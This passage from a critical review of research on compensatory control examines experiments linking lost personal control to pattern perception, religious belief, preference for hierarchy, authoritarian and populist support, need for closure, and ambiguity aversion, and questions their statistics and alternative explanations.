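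Whitson and Galinsky attribute the investments to the false memory. But an investor could also sensibly avoid B because there was only half as much information about it as about A. Someone averse to ambiguity would prefer A, perhaps especially when the market looked dangerous. Aversion to ambiguity does not explain why participants remembered an extra bad report, but a gloomy headline might, if it led them to overestimate bad news about both companies. The article gives the remembered numbers only for B, so readers cannot check this. A volatile market is also unpredictable for everyone, whether or not they feel in control of their own lives.

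### Self-affirmation and the pattern of results

The sixth experiment tested whether the distress of lacking control causes people to see patterns. If it does, relieving the distress should stop them from seeing the patterns. Two groups recalled an event they could not control and then filled in a questionnaire about a value. One group answered questions about the value they had earlier called most important to them, a standard way of making people feel secure, and the other about their least important value. A third group did not recall any event.

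People who had written about lacking control and then considered an unimportant value "saw" images in 45 percent of the empty pictures. Those who instead considered their most important value saw them in 27 percent, about the same as the 29 percent in the group that recalled nothing. Judgements about conspiracies followed the same pattern. Thinking about honesty or family gives a person no new information about a grainy picture, so the result suggests that feelings play a part. But no group affirmed a value without first recalling a loss of control, so the experiment does not rule out the possibility that self-affirmation makes anyone more careful about reporting images.

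The *p*-values depend on how one compares the three groups. Whitson and Galinsky had predicted that one group would differ from the other two, and that comparison gave *p*-values of 0.03 for the pictures and 0.04 for conspiracies. A general test for any difference among the three gave 0.09 and 0.13. Testing only the predicted difference is legitimate when researchers make the prediction in advance, but in 2008 psychologists seldom registered their predictions publicly.

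Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that only large effects can reach significance in small samples and that their results were consistent across studies. The effects were large, with a *d* of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. But as with Langer's lottery, small studies that reach significance will show large effects even if the true effect is small.

The consistency of these results is less reassuring than it looks. Of the ten main comparisons in the six experiments, nine have *p*-values from 0.02 to 0.05, and the tenth, for the empty pictures, has a *p*-value of 0.09. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the usual target, more than half of the *p*-values should be below 0.01, but none is. (The experiment in the note had a lower *p*-value, 0.002.) Several pairs of comparisons come from the same participants, so the ten tests are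 not independent, and luck could have produced the pattern. Still, so many *p*-values just within the 0.05 limit are what one would expect if unsuccessful studies or measures had gone unreported.

### Blaming the pill

The link that *On the belief in God* found between anxiety and belief has another possible explanation. A blogger on Patheos (2009), a website about religion, was struck by the very low belief among people who had stayed calm after the threat. Perhaps the least religious people were simply the hardest to frighten, and anxiety had not driven anyone towards God. The experiment could not settle this, because the researchers measured people's anxiety and did not assign them to be anxious or calm.

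Kay, Moscovitch and Laurin (2010) used random assignment in *Randomness, Attributions of Arousal, and Belief in God*. Bownds (2010) quotes their account of the procedure in *Thoughts of randomness enhance supernatural beliefs*. Every participant swallowed a pill described as a herbal supplement. The researchers told half of them that it sometimes caused arousal as a side effect, and the other half that it had no side effects. Participants also saw either words related to randomness or other, equally negative words.

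The method depends on how people interpret their own bodily sensations. Suppose that thoughts of randomness make someone tense. If they believe the pill is harmless, they have to find another cause and may feel that the world is disturbing, but if they expect the pill to cause arousal, they can blame the pill. If belief in God helps people cope with tension about randomness, only those who think the pill is harmless should need it.

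The results matched this prediction. Words about randomness increased belief in supernatural sources of control, such as God and karma, compared with the other negative words. The increase disappeared among people who could blame the pill. Since both sets of words were negative, unpleasantness alone cannot explain the increase. The words about chance also seem to have done more than start people thinking about what causes events, because otherwise a warning about side effects should have made no difference.

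This experiment was ingenious, but its words threatened order directly, so it did not test the effect of losing personal control. That design suits a theory in which order is the basic need, but it doesn't show whether losing control of one event makes a person anxious about order in general. The experiment was also small. Hoogeveen and colleagues list it among the early studies with fewer than 50 people in the comparison of interest, and when an effect disappears in a small group, chance may be the reason.

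### When the orderly answer is bad news

A controlling God and a competent government offer order, but most people would also welcome them for other reasons. To separate the desire for order from the desire for a good outcome, researchers need a case in which the two conflict. In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of a doctoral thesis, Bastiaan Rutjens argues that if people who lack control prefer a theory in which decline is certain to a more hopeful but uncertain one, their need for order must outweigh their desire for a good outcome.

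In the disease experiment that Friesen describes, threatening participants' sense of control made more of them choose the account with fixed stages, despite its worse outlook. Wishful thinking or a general desire for comfort would have pushed them towards the more hopeful account. The experiment therefore rules out these explanations, which Kay's questions about a creator could not do because people can find a creator reassuring.

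Gloom is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants in this line of research usually have to argue that the future is uncontrollable, which may make a bleak prognosis seem more believable. Participants here were choosing between theories about Alzheimer's disease, not between diseases they might have, so they could have chosen a grim theory because it sounded true. However, arguing that the future is unpredictable should also make an unpredictable illness seem more plausible, which would work against the result.

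The companion experiments on grief and moral development help with this problem, because the version with stages is not obviously the sadder one. In one of the moral development experiments, Rutjens, van Harreveld, van der Pligt and colleagues (2013), in *Steps, stages, and structure*, found that the stages appealed to people mainly because of their fixed sequence, not just because of their neat labels.

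Another experiment in the series connected the preference for stages to Whitson and Galinsky's work. Participants under a control threat saw more patterns that were not there, and this tendency statistically accounted for their preference for stages. The result fits the theory because it suggests that one wish for order produces both effects. But the researchers did not manipulate how many patterns people saw, so some other consequence of the threat, such as haste or a greater willingness to agree, might have affected both measures.

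It is also unclear how much control these participants felt they had lost. Noordewier and Rutjens later used the same procedure and got very similar averages on the questions that checked whether it worked. The students rated their control over the event they recalled at 1.81 out of 7. Asked whether they were the actor in their own life (1) or its director (7), they averaged 4.25, just above the midpoint. That study had no comparison group, so this average might have been higher without the task. But the theory is about believing that one's life is out of control, and people can easily remember being powerless on a delayed train without believing that.

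### Faith in progress

In *Start making sense*, Rutjens (2012) extended the search for order to belief in human progress. People who lacked control objected more strongly to an essay that called progress an illusion. They were also more willing to invest in research, which In-Mind specifies as stem cell and nanotechnology research. In a study outside the laboratory, airline passengers, who have handed control to a pilot, defended progress more than people who were not flying. Being on an aeroplane may also have contributed to this difference by reminding passengers of what technology has achieved.

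Belief in scientific progress is a less demanding test than the one involving the disease, because progress would bring order, good outcomes and more future control together. Someone who feels helpless has a practical reason to hope that scientists will do better. The more useful experiments tested whether such a belief restores a sense of order. Participants read a fake newspaper article that either described science as advancing rapidly or questioned its advances. Those who read the optimistic article saw the world as more orderly. Most of the early studies did not test this effect, and show only that people turn to a belief after a threat.

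According to Rutjens, people became less motivated to act for themselves after reading about rapid progress. This fits the idea that personal control and outside order can replace each other, since someone who already has enough order has less need to act. It is hard to reconcile with the later view that people want order as a basis for action. On that view, the reassuring article should have encouraged them to act.

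## Experiments on hierarchy, groups and strong leaders

Students give up little by telling an experimenter that God is in control or that a disease has five stages. Wanting a hierarchy has a bigger drawback, because most people in one have to take orders from someone above them. Still, if losing control makes people want structure, it might even make them want a boss. Friesen tested this idea in six studies, then published them with a seventh in a 2014 journal article written with Kay and two other colleagues.

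Friesen recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 to 75 cents each. Friesen asked 73 of them how well various words described hierarchical and equal groups, to establish that people see hierarchy as orderly. They rated hierarchy as more structured, predictable, stable and efficient. They rated equality as more chaotic, but also as fairer, more natural and closer to how people ought to organise themselves. If a threat to people's sense of control moved them towards hierarchy, it would therefore move them away from their own ideal.

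### Seeing and wanting a hierarchy

In the first experiment, 99 people wrote about an event they could not control or one they could. They then read about students planning a presentation or couples planning a holiday, and rated how much each character influenced the decision and dominated the others. Friesen measured perceived hierarchy by how widely these ratings differed between characters. The average variance was 2.70 among people who had written about lacking control and 2.23 among the rest, a *d* of about 0.4. But using the ends of a rating scale more freely also raises the variance, so people who were merely agitated could appear to see more hierarchy.

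Friesen then measured people's preference for hierarchy rather than their perception of it. Each of 168 people read an article about a volatile economy, the randomness of the world in general, or farmers who were doing well. They then said how much they agreed that, for example, every company needs one boss in charge of everyone else. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 5.05 after the economic article, 4.84 after the article on randomness and 4.66 after the farming article.

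Friesen combined the two threatening articles, compared them with the farming article, and found a significant difference (*p* = 0.02). Most of that difference came from the article on the economy. The averages and standard deviations imply that the article on randomness did not reliably raise the preference by itself, although it was the closer test of a theory about randomness. Someone who has read that the economy is full of hidden dangers has a business reason to want one person who can decide quickly. Friesen checked the articles only by asking participants how volatile the economy was, so it is unclear whether either article lowered anyone's sense of personal control.

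The next experiment used Kay's method of asking for pleasant events. Some of the 85 participants wrote about good things they had not controlled, such as a lottery win or an unexpected bonus, and others wrote about good things they had made happen, such as a promotion. The first group wanted more hierarchy at work (5.04 versus 4.66), again with a *d* of about 0.4. Low mood is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups wrote about pleasant events.

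Participants in this experiment also completed a questionnaire on their need for structure. Those with a strong need favoured hierarchy whichever event they recalled. The control threat mainly affected those with a weak need, who came to want about as much hierarchy as the others, though the evidence that the threat affected the two groups differently was marginal (*p* = 0.07). Friesen had expected this difference, reasoning that people who always want structure do not need a threat to make them want it. Noordewier and Rutjens, however, had predicted and found stronger reactions in people with a strong need for structure. The two results are compatible, because Noordewier and Rutjens measured distress and Friesen measured preference, but a theory that can explain either pattern gains little support from finding one of them.

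### When the hierarchy is a mess

All of these results could also be explained without a desire for order. People who have just felt powerless may want power, and a hierarchy offers some chance of getting it. They may also prefer what they know, and most workplaces are hierarchies. To test these explanations, Friesen changed how orderly a hierarchy seemed without removing its ranks.

After the same writing task, about half of 141 participants read in a short passage that hierarchical companies can look orderly but be quite unstructured in practice, because employees compete for power and are unsure of their duties. They also read about advantages, such as extra effort and flexibility. The others read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they liked hierarchy at work and reported whether they would rather invest in, manage or work for a hierarchical company or a more equal one.

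Among participants who had read the passage, the control threat made hierarchy less attractive (*p* = 0.02, *d* ≈ 0.5). Among the other participants it made hierarchy somewhat more attractive, as before, but this time the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.26). The two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.02).

This reversal is the best evidence in the series that threatened people are attracted to order rather than rank. A disorderly hierarchy still has bosses and promotions, and competition for power should suit anyone who hopes to rise. If threatened people wanted status, they should have liked this hierarchy at least as much as unthreatened participants did. The same is true if they wanted something familiar, since the passage did not make hierarchies any less common. The passage's negativity alone can't explain the reversal either, because the unthreatened participants read it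 too. A reversal is also more informative than a null result, because a confusing passage or inattentive readers could erase an effect but would give threatened people no reason to like hierarchy less than others did.

The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Friesen excluded 14 people for careless answers, some after looking through the responses by hand. With nobody excluded, the pattern stayed the same, but Friesen reports only that the *p*-values of interest were below 0.20. The passage also described conflict and unclear duties, and people who feel helpless might fear office politics more than disorder itself. A useful companion experiment would describe an egalitarian company with clear roles and fixed rules. If people are drawn to order itself, a control threat should make that company more appealing too.

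In the last experiment, 69 people rated the appeal of 20 jobs. Half the jobs were hierarchy-enhancing, meaning that they maintain differences between social groups. For example, a human resources officer who promoted merit policies counted as hierarchy-enhancing, but one who promoted employment equity did not. Recalling a loss of control made the hierarchy-enhancing jobs more attractive, whether they were high in status (*d* = 0.55) or low (*d* = 0.56), and had no effect on the appeal of the others. The result for low-status jobs is further evidence against the idea that people were seeking rank. It is weaker evidence that they were seeking order, because nobody had checked whether people regard merit policies as more orderly than equity policies. People who have just recalled a loss of control might also like merit policies because these promise to reward effort.

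Friesen pooled five comparisons of threatened and unthreatened people, including one from an extra sample of 84, and got an average *d* of 0.41. The pool includes two nonsignificant comparisons, which counts in its favour. But all five come from one researcher's online studies, and the thesis does not mention preregistration.

### Clear-cut groups

A group can be orderly without ranks if its members are alike and agree on what they stand for. Social psychologists call such a group high in entitativity, meaning it looks like a single distinct unit. *Uncertainty, entitativity, and group identification* (Hogg, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) examined how this quality affects people who are unsure of themselves. According to a summary by Sherman, Hogg and Maitner (2009), uncertain people identified more strongly with clear-cut groups than with loose ones. In Macmillan's *Group Identification Reduces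 Uncertainty*, a textbook figure based on these data, participants had only just encountered the clear-cut group, so old loyalties cannot explain its appeal.

Hogg's theory predicts this result, but so does compensatory control theory, because a clearly defined group is also a source of structure. An experimenter could separate the two theories by offering uncertain people a choice between such a group and a source of structure that is not a group.

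*Self-uncertainty and group identification*, a pooled analysis of 35 studies with 4,657 participants, found that the relation between uncertainty and identification varied with how researchers induced or measured uncertainty. It was strongest when people were uncertain about their social identity (*r* = −0.26, or about 7 percent of the variation). More uncertain people identified less with their group, which seems to contradict Hogg's view that uncertainty drives people into groups. But Hogg also expects membership to relieve uncertainty, which would make committed members less uncertain than others. Because these two processes push the correlation in opposite directions, a positive, negative or zero correlation in a survey would be consistent with the theory. Only experiments that make people uncertain can test whether uncertainty leads them to identify with groups.

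### Groups that want change

In an early test of Fritsche's group-based control theory, Stollberg and colleagues reminded German students of how little control they had and then asked about possible changes to university teaching. These students were more supportive of changes that most German students favoured, but not of changes that mainly foreign students favoured. They seemed to be siding with their own group, regardless of their views on change in general.

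In the second of Stollberg and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the only one they preregistered, helpless students sided with their group only when it wanted change. But their support for change was nearly as high without the group's backing. They averaged 4.51 out of 7 for changes that most German students supported and 4.40 for changes with no clear majority behind them. For proposals to keep things as they were, they averaged 3.89 with or without their group's support. They seem to have cared about whether a proposal promised change, and the group's opinion made little difference. Stollberg and colleagues suggest that students may have read the roughly 50 percent support for proposals without a clear majority as a moderate group norm, or hoped that change would become the norm. Both explanations are possible, but neither was part of the prediction.

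Both readings are hard to reconcile with the idea that losing control makes people conservative. Jost and colleagues have proposed that threatened people resist change, a "conservative shift", and compensatory control theorists expect the same after a loss of control. But in the first experiment, helpless students who identified strongly with German students had a lower opinion of the group's proposal to preserve the status quo than similar students who had written about feeling powerful. Participants in that experiment generally preferred proposals that the researchers had framed as preserving current practice, so a general liking for reform does not explain the result.

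The evidence against a conservative shift also has limits. Students who felt helpless were not reliably more supportive of their group's change than those who felt powerful. The proposals concerned student mobility, the range of degree subjects and research without a practical purpose, none of which threatened to make a student's life chaotic. Some students may also have felt helpless because of their university, which would give them a practical reason to want it to change. Stollberg and colleagues cite pooled analyses that found a conservative shift after threats, though liberal group norms could override it.

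The results therefore rule out only the simple claim that people who lose control always defend what exists. Friesen's reversal is also evidence against that claim, since threatened people turned against a familiar kind of workplace once it looked disorderly. If the welder's town now looks chaotic under its present leaders, he may see a radical challenger as the candidate who would bring order.

### From social breakdown to a strong leader

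Anomie is sociologists' term for a breakdown of a society's norms and leadership. In *When lack of control leads to uncertainty*, Neerdaels, Teymoori and colleagues (2024) proposed that perceived anomie leads to support for authoritarian rule in several steps. In their account, people who think their society is falling apart feel that they have no influence over politics. After repeatedly failing to influence it, they can no longer make sense of it. They then want a strong leader who promises order and meaning.

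The researchers first analysed a representative German survey of 1,504 adults from 2006. The answers fitted the chain, although the indirect path from anomie to authoritarianism was small, and no direct link between the two remained once the researchers had accounted for powerlessness and uncertainty. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 846 Americans in all, each testing part of the chain. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, describes the procedures:

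- In the first experiment, participants read about a future United States with eroding morals and ineffective leaders, about a cohesive and well-governed one, or about architecture. The description of breakdown made people feel more powerless and more favourable to authoritarianism.
- In the second, participants imagined a society in which ordinary people had influence over the government or one in which they had none. Those who imagined having none found politics more uncertain.
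- In the third, participants read a description that made politics seem either uncertain or predictable. Those who read the uncertain version were more likely to support a strong leader who might bypass democratic rules.

Testing each link by random assignment is much better than inferring the whole chain from a survey. But on Dolan's account, none of the experiments lowered people's political control and then measured their support for authoritarianism, which would be the most direct test of compensatory control. Each link could hold without the whole chain holding, because each step could affect different people. For example, powerlessness might confuse only people who follow politics closely, while confusion might make strong leaders more appealing only to people who ignore politics. Each experiment would then find an effect on average, though nobody would go through the whole sequence.

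The first experiment also allows a more practical explanation. Its account of breakdown included ineffective leaders, and reading about weak leaders is an obvious reason to want stronger ones. An earlier experiment, described in PsyPost's *Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division*, has a similar problem. In it, 399 Americans read about a fictional society, and those who read that it was morally divided saw a greater need for a strong leader. A divided society may really need someone who can settle disputes.

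Political control is different from personal control. A rich businesswoman may run her own life as she likes and still feel that she has no influence over the government. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* presents survey evidence that people who thought citizens had less political influence were more authoritarian and placed more trust in an authoritarian leader.

In *How Voter Support for Authoritarianism Is Linked to Political Anomie*, Troester, who co-wrote the paper with Neerdaels, thinks powerlessness alone does not explain the appeal of authoritarians, and stresses the need for order and meaning. Troester therefore advises democratic leaders to explain their actions clearly. This advice fits the idea that order is the basic need, but the experiments did not test whether clear explanations reduce support for authoritarians.

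A sense of social breakdown does not always favour authoritarians. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling, people may want bold change* summarises studies from the United States and the United Kingdom in which people who saw society as deteriorating were more likely to want drastic change, which can increase support for wealth taxes. The same perception can also reduce support for such policies by making people distrustful.

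Other researchers explain the appeal of strong leaders without assuming that people need order. Zhu, Yan and Chang (2025), in *From Reading to Following*, distinguish dominant leaders, who rule by intimidation, from prestigious ones, whom people follow for their skill and generosity. They argue that people usually prefer prestige but accept more dominance in dangerous or competitive conditions, when a leader may have to fight rivals and punish cheats. They cite Kakkar and Sivanathan's 2017 surveys, among other evidence.

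In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, with 89 people, participants preferred prestigious leaders, but less so after reading about zero-sum competition. In the second, 61 people saw leaders' faces looking to one side, and the researchers measured how much faster participants responded to objects on that side. After reading about danger, people followed the gaze of dominant leaders more than they did in a neutral setting. These samples are small, but in most experiments on leaders, a frightening description can make a strong leader more useful as well as more comforting.

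### Two leaflets in Warsaw

Gąsiorowska and Szatkowska (2026), in *Sense of Control and Voting Preferences*, avoided this problem by threatening participants' sense of control in a way unrelated to politics. They asked 100 university students in Warsaw to describe an important event in their lives over which they had felt in control, or one over which they had felt a complete loss of control. Each student then read a leaflet for an invented candidate. The photograph and layout were always the same, but one version praised freedom and equality under a logo of scales, and the other praised strength, order and hierarchy under a logo of an aurochs, a kind of wild ox.

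The task changed how much control the students felt, which averaged 5.58 out of 7 in one group and 3.70 in the other. The table shows their average ratings of the candidate and the party, and their willingness to vote for them. Each rating is the sum of four seven-point scales, and willingness to vote is the sum of two answers.

| | In control: democrat | In control: authoritarian | Not in control: democrat | Not in control: authoritarian |
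|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 20.50 | 15.92 | 16.69 | 17.71 |
| Party | 20.79 | 15.15 | 16.12 | 17.83 |
| Voting intention | 10.25 | 6.42 | 7.00 | 8.25 |

Students who had recalled being in control clearly preferred the democrat. Those who had recalled losing control had no clear preference, since the authoritarian's lead of 1.25 points in voting intention is within the range of chance. Recalling a loss of control significantly lowered voting intention for the democrat, from 10.25 to 7.00. The rise for the authoritarian, from 6.42 to 8.25, was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.07). Compensatory control theory is mainly about what people turn to when they lose control, but this experiment gives better evidence that losing control reduces support for a democrat than that it increases support for an authoritarian.

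The experiment had no neutral group, so it is possible that recalling success raised students' ratings of the democratic candidate and recalling failure had little effect. A bad mood alone would not explain the pattern, because it should have lowered the ratings of both candidates. The authoritarian leaflet promised both strength and order, so the students may have been responding to either.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The published averages and standard deviations for voting intention imply a *d* of about 1.5 for the democrat's loss, far larger than anything Friesen found and very large for a few minutes of writing. They also imply an *F* statistic of about 27 for this comparison, but the article reports 4.31. Either value would be significant, but at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The article does not mention preregistration.

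### Whether populism makes people feel in control

If people turn to populism because they lack control, adopting populist ideas should make them feel more in control. Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 733 participants, reported in *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes*. Drawing on Fritsche's theory, they reasoned that populist thinking should make individuals feel like members of a powerful group. Populists divide society into a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and almost anyone can count themselves among the people, who share a common will and a fight against the elite.

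In the first two experiments, participants prepared to argue against raising the retirement age to 75 in a debate that never took place. Half had to argue like populists, claiming that all the people agreed and that a corrupt elite was ignoring them. The other half had to argue like pluralists, presenting their position as one personal view among others. All participants then answered questions about their control over the debate, public discussion of retirement and their lives, and about the control they had through the group of people who shared their view.

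The preregistered simple comparisons showed no significant difference in either experiment, the first with 126 people online and the second with 211 in a laboratory. But the populist group had felt less comfortable with their way of arguing. When Hoppe and colleagues adjusted for comfort, which they had not planned to do, the populist group reported more control overall in both experiments (*d* = 0.44 and 0.31).

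Adjusting for comfort can create an effect where none exists, because the task itself changed how comfortable people felt. If arguing like a populist makes most people uneasy, and only the very self-assured stay comfortable, then comparing equally comfortable people would set self-assured populists against ordinary pluralists. The populists would report more control even if the task had no effect on their sense of control.

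The third experiment, with 396 people, dealt with this by asking for slogans instead of a debate, and the two groups felt equally comfortable. Before writing, participants recalled a pleasant event that they had or had not controlled. Hoppe and colleagues predicted that populism would increase felt control most among those who had recalled a lack of it. Instead, the difference was larger among people who had recalled being in control. In that group, populists averaged 5.13 on overall control and pluralists 4.90, though this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Among those who had recalled lacking control, populists averaged 5.01 and pluralists 5.04. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people adopt populism to make up for a lack of control.

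Hoppe and colleagues suggest that people reminded of their helplessness may have exaggerated their control anyway, or that the reminder weakened the effect of the populist task. They did find, without any adjustment, that populists believed more strongly than pluralists that their slogans would have an influence (*p* = 0.02). But one of the questions was whether the slogans would convince everyone, and the populists had just been writing that everyone already agreed. The pluralists had been writing that others saw things differently, which could have lowered their confidence, and there was no neutral group that wrote without either instruction. People's sense of control through the group, the step that Fritsche's theory depends on, did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments.

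The third experiment also provides evidence about the method that Kay and Friesen used. Participants who recalled an uncontrolled event rated their control over that event at 2.39 out of 7, compared with 5.63 among the other participants. Yet when they later answered 21 questions about their control over their slogans, the public debate and their lives, they scored no lower overall than the others. The slogan task came in between, so an early effect may have worn off. Remembering a windfall may also never have made them feel less in control.

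## Whether uncertain people look for information or stop looking

People can reduce uncertainty by looking for more information or by settling on an answer and looking no further. A welder who wants to know why his factory closed can study the steel trade, or he can accept the first explanation he hears and ignore others. Compensatory control theorists mostly expect people to settle on an answer, since believing in a controlling God, or that a disease progresses in fixed stages, gives them a sense of order without further inquiry. But someone who has lost control also has a practical reason to investigate, because better information might restore it.

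### Seizing and freezing

Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster set out the main theory of settling on an answer in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996). It concerns the need for closure, which is the wish for any firm answer. This need is stronger in some people than in others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. People with a strong need try to reach an answer as soon as possible ("seizing") and then keep it for as long as possible ("freezing").

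A strong need for closure should make people easy to persuade before they have an opinion and hard to persuade afterwards. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested this in 1993 with mock jurors, who discussed a lawsuit with a partner who held the opposite view. A noisy computer printer made thinking more tiresome for some of them. Compared with jurors who didn't hear the noise, those who did yielded less to their partner if they had received enough information beforehand to form an opinion, and more if they had received too little.

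Time pressure has a similar effect. In experiments that Kruglanski and Tallie Freund published in 1983, people judging a stranger relied more on what they had learned first if they were short of time, and less if they expected others to evaluate their judgement.

Noise and haste also make people less able to think, which could explain much of this even if people had no desire for closure. A distracted juror with no opinion may fail to find counterarguments, and one with an opinion may fail to take in new arguments. Expecting an evaluation gives people a reason to think harder but no extra time, so its effect is harder to explain this way.

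Findings on differences between people agree with those on noise and time pressure. *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits* (Rautu, 2018) describes early findings from Webster and Kruglanski's questionnaire on the need for closure. High scorers asked for less information before making a judgement, spent less time making it and felt more confident in it.

### How many beads people want to see

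Psychologists often measure how much evidence people want with the beads task. Participants see two jars, one with 85 black and 15 white beads and the other with the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one of the jars without revealing which, and participants stop the draws when they feel sure which jar it is. If each bead goes back into the jar, one black bead makes the mostly black jar 85 percent likely, and a second raises that to 97 percent. Someone who stops after two black beads may have judged the evidence well.

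Researchers have made opposite predictions about people high in intolerance of uncertainty, who worry about possible bad events however unlikely. These people might draw more beads because they fear choosing wrongly, or fewer because deciding ends their anxiety. In Rautu's review, two studies found that they drew more, one found that they drew fewer, and four found no reliable relation. Researchers agreed that people with a strong need for closure would draw fewer beads, but none of the four studies Rautu cites confirmed this.

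The task may be partly responsible. Most versions use at most three pairs of jars, so each person's score depends on very few decisions. People who understand statistics may also draw more beads because they know that small samples are unreliable, whatever they feel about uncertainty.

Rautu tried to improve on this by asking 270 students to judge beads, blurred images and words with missing letters, and letting them ask for more information each time. Rautu counted how often each student asked for very little or a great deal, and replaced the usual personality scales with four narrower traits. Rautu predicted that students who found uncertainty distressing would gather too much information, that those who thought in black and white would gather too little, and that those who preferred structure would gather more and be more accurate. The four traits predicted different behaviour, and predicted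 it better than the usual scales. But Rautu decided to analyse the extreme responses separately only after collecting the data, so the result needs repeating.

If people who like order also investigate carefully, a threat to their sense of control could make them want more order without making them stop looking for information.

### More careful reading after a loss of control

Pittman and D'Agostino (1989), in *Motivation and cognition*, found that losing control can make people more attentive. In their first experiment, participants who had just lost control were better than others at recognising pairs of sentences they had read and at identifying what the pairs implied. In two further experiments, they were better at recognising both the facts in a text and the inferences that followed from it. The results suggested that these participants had taken in more while reading, rather than searched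 their memories harder afterwards. Pittman and D'Agostino concluded that people who lose control study new material carefully so that they can predict and control what happens next.

The same effort to work out how things fit together could explain both this conclusion and Whitson and Galinsky's finding that people without control see objects in pictures of random dots, though the two seem to conflict. People who make that effort when reading a text can find real connections, and people who search random dots hard enough may imagine connections that aren't there.

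People who lose control do not always try harder. In Pittman and D'Agostino's third experiment, raising participants' concerns about their self-esteem reversed the effect, and those who had lost control remembered less. Pittman and D'Agostino think these participants stopped trying in order to protect themselves, since failing without effort is less humiliating than failing after doing one's best.

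Whether people keep looking for information may also depend on how long the loss of control lasts. Sedek, Kofta and other psychologists have suggested that people respond to a loss of control with extra effort, which eventually exhausts them. An unemployed welder might read every job advertisement in his first month out of work and none in his tenth. Most laboratory threats to control last a few minutes, so the results may better reflect people's early response.

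### What decides between searching and settling

*Motivated thinking*, a review of how wishes affect reasoning, distinguishes people who want a particular conclusion from people who would accept any conclusion with a certain quality, such as accuracy or clarity. An uncertain person who mainly wants accuracy has a reason to keep looking for information, while one who mainly wants clarity has a reason to stop.

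Whether uncertain people look for more information or settle on an answer seems to depend on their circumstances. They search when they expect information to be useful, can spare the effort and will have to answer for their mistakes. They settle when thinking is tiring, time is short or a failed attempt would embarrass them. Someone who already has an answer is more likely to defend it than to check it. No experiment described above varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is unknown.

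People who want a particular conclusion may avoid information altogether. Most people at risk of inheriting Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, decline the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors checked their portfolios less often after the market had fallen. Declining a test can be sensible when no cure exists and the result might affect one's insurance. People who decline would also rather stay uncertain than risk hearing the answer they fear, which is the opposite of what a need for closure would produce. On the standard questionnaire, preferring bad news to continued uncertainty counts as a sign of that need.

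### How common ambiguity aversion is

Economists usually study a simpler situation, in which people must bet without a chance to learn more. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collected 40 experiments based on Ellsberg's urns. The share of participants who were ambiguity averse ranged from 8 to 93 percent, with a median of 58.5 percent. According to *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (Eichberger and Pirner, 2018), the version published in 2015 covers 39 experiments and has a median of 59 percent.

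Some of these people may not have cared which urn they used and chose the known one only because they had to pick one. The average was 51 percent in the experiments that tested for a strict preference, for example by offering a larger prize for the ambiguous bet.

Oechssler and Roomets also ran an experiment in which nobody could have rigged the urn. Students hammered nails into a board without knowing its purpose. Rubber balls would later bounce down between the nails into bags, and where they landed would determine how many of the 30 marbles were blue and how many were yellow. The rest were green. Each student made a single bet, for 6 euros, on green or on one of the other two colours. In one version 9 marbles were green, so a student with no reason to favour blue or yellow should have expected 10.5 of each and bet on one of them.

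Oechssler and Roomets estimate that about 40 percent of the students were ambiguity averse. A single bet cannot prove this of any one student, because a student offered yellow might have guessed that yellow would be rare. But when experimenters ask for several bets, they often pay for only one, chosen at random, which lets participants spread their bets so that the unknown odds cancel out. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as one combined problem in this way, which can make them look indifferent to ambiguity.

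Ambiguity aversion also depends on the odds and on whether people stand to gain or lose. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested more than 500 people and found the usual aversion when participants had a moderate chance of winning something. When the chance was low or participants could lose money, they were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option. This limits what we can learn from the urns about people in trouble. The welder mainly faces possible losses, so he may not avoid ambiguity at all.

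### Why people avoid the unknown urn

People may avoid ambiguous bets because they suspect a trick. In most experiments the experimenter knows what is in the urn and the participant does not, and it is often wise not to bet against someone who knows more. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, therefore let other participants create the ambiguity. Each of 418 people in Zurich sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley face. They then said how much they valued bets on a fair coin and bets on which symbol most of the others had sent. In 14 of 16 sessions the symbols were more popular than the coin. Participants also preferred the symbols in later sessions, when their choice of bet could earn them 4 euros.

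However, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, perhaps because they expected others to think as they did. If they believed this gave them a better than even chance, they had good reason to prefer the symbols even if they disliked ambiguity. Chen accepts that such confidence could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity. Suspicion also doesn't explain Oechssler and Roomets's results, because students avoided the unknown colours about as often when the nails determined the mix as when a person could have.

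People may instead dislike complicated bets. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, offered participants simple and complex lotteries with known odds, and one like Ellsberg's urn with unknown odds. They concluded that aversion to complexity plays a separate and important part. Similarly, Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that the people who avoided ambiguity were mostly those who misjudged compound lotteries, in which one draw with known odds determines the odds of the next. Later experiments by Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link between avoiding ambiguity and misjudging compound lotteries.

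Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested whether economists' models of ambiguity aversion describe what people do. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. Another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could win $10 by betting on white from the first box, or on green or yellow from the second. Before the bet took effect, a participant acting as monitor would draw two balls from the second box, putting each one back. The others had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

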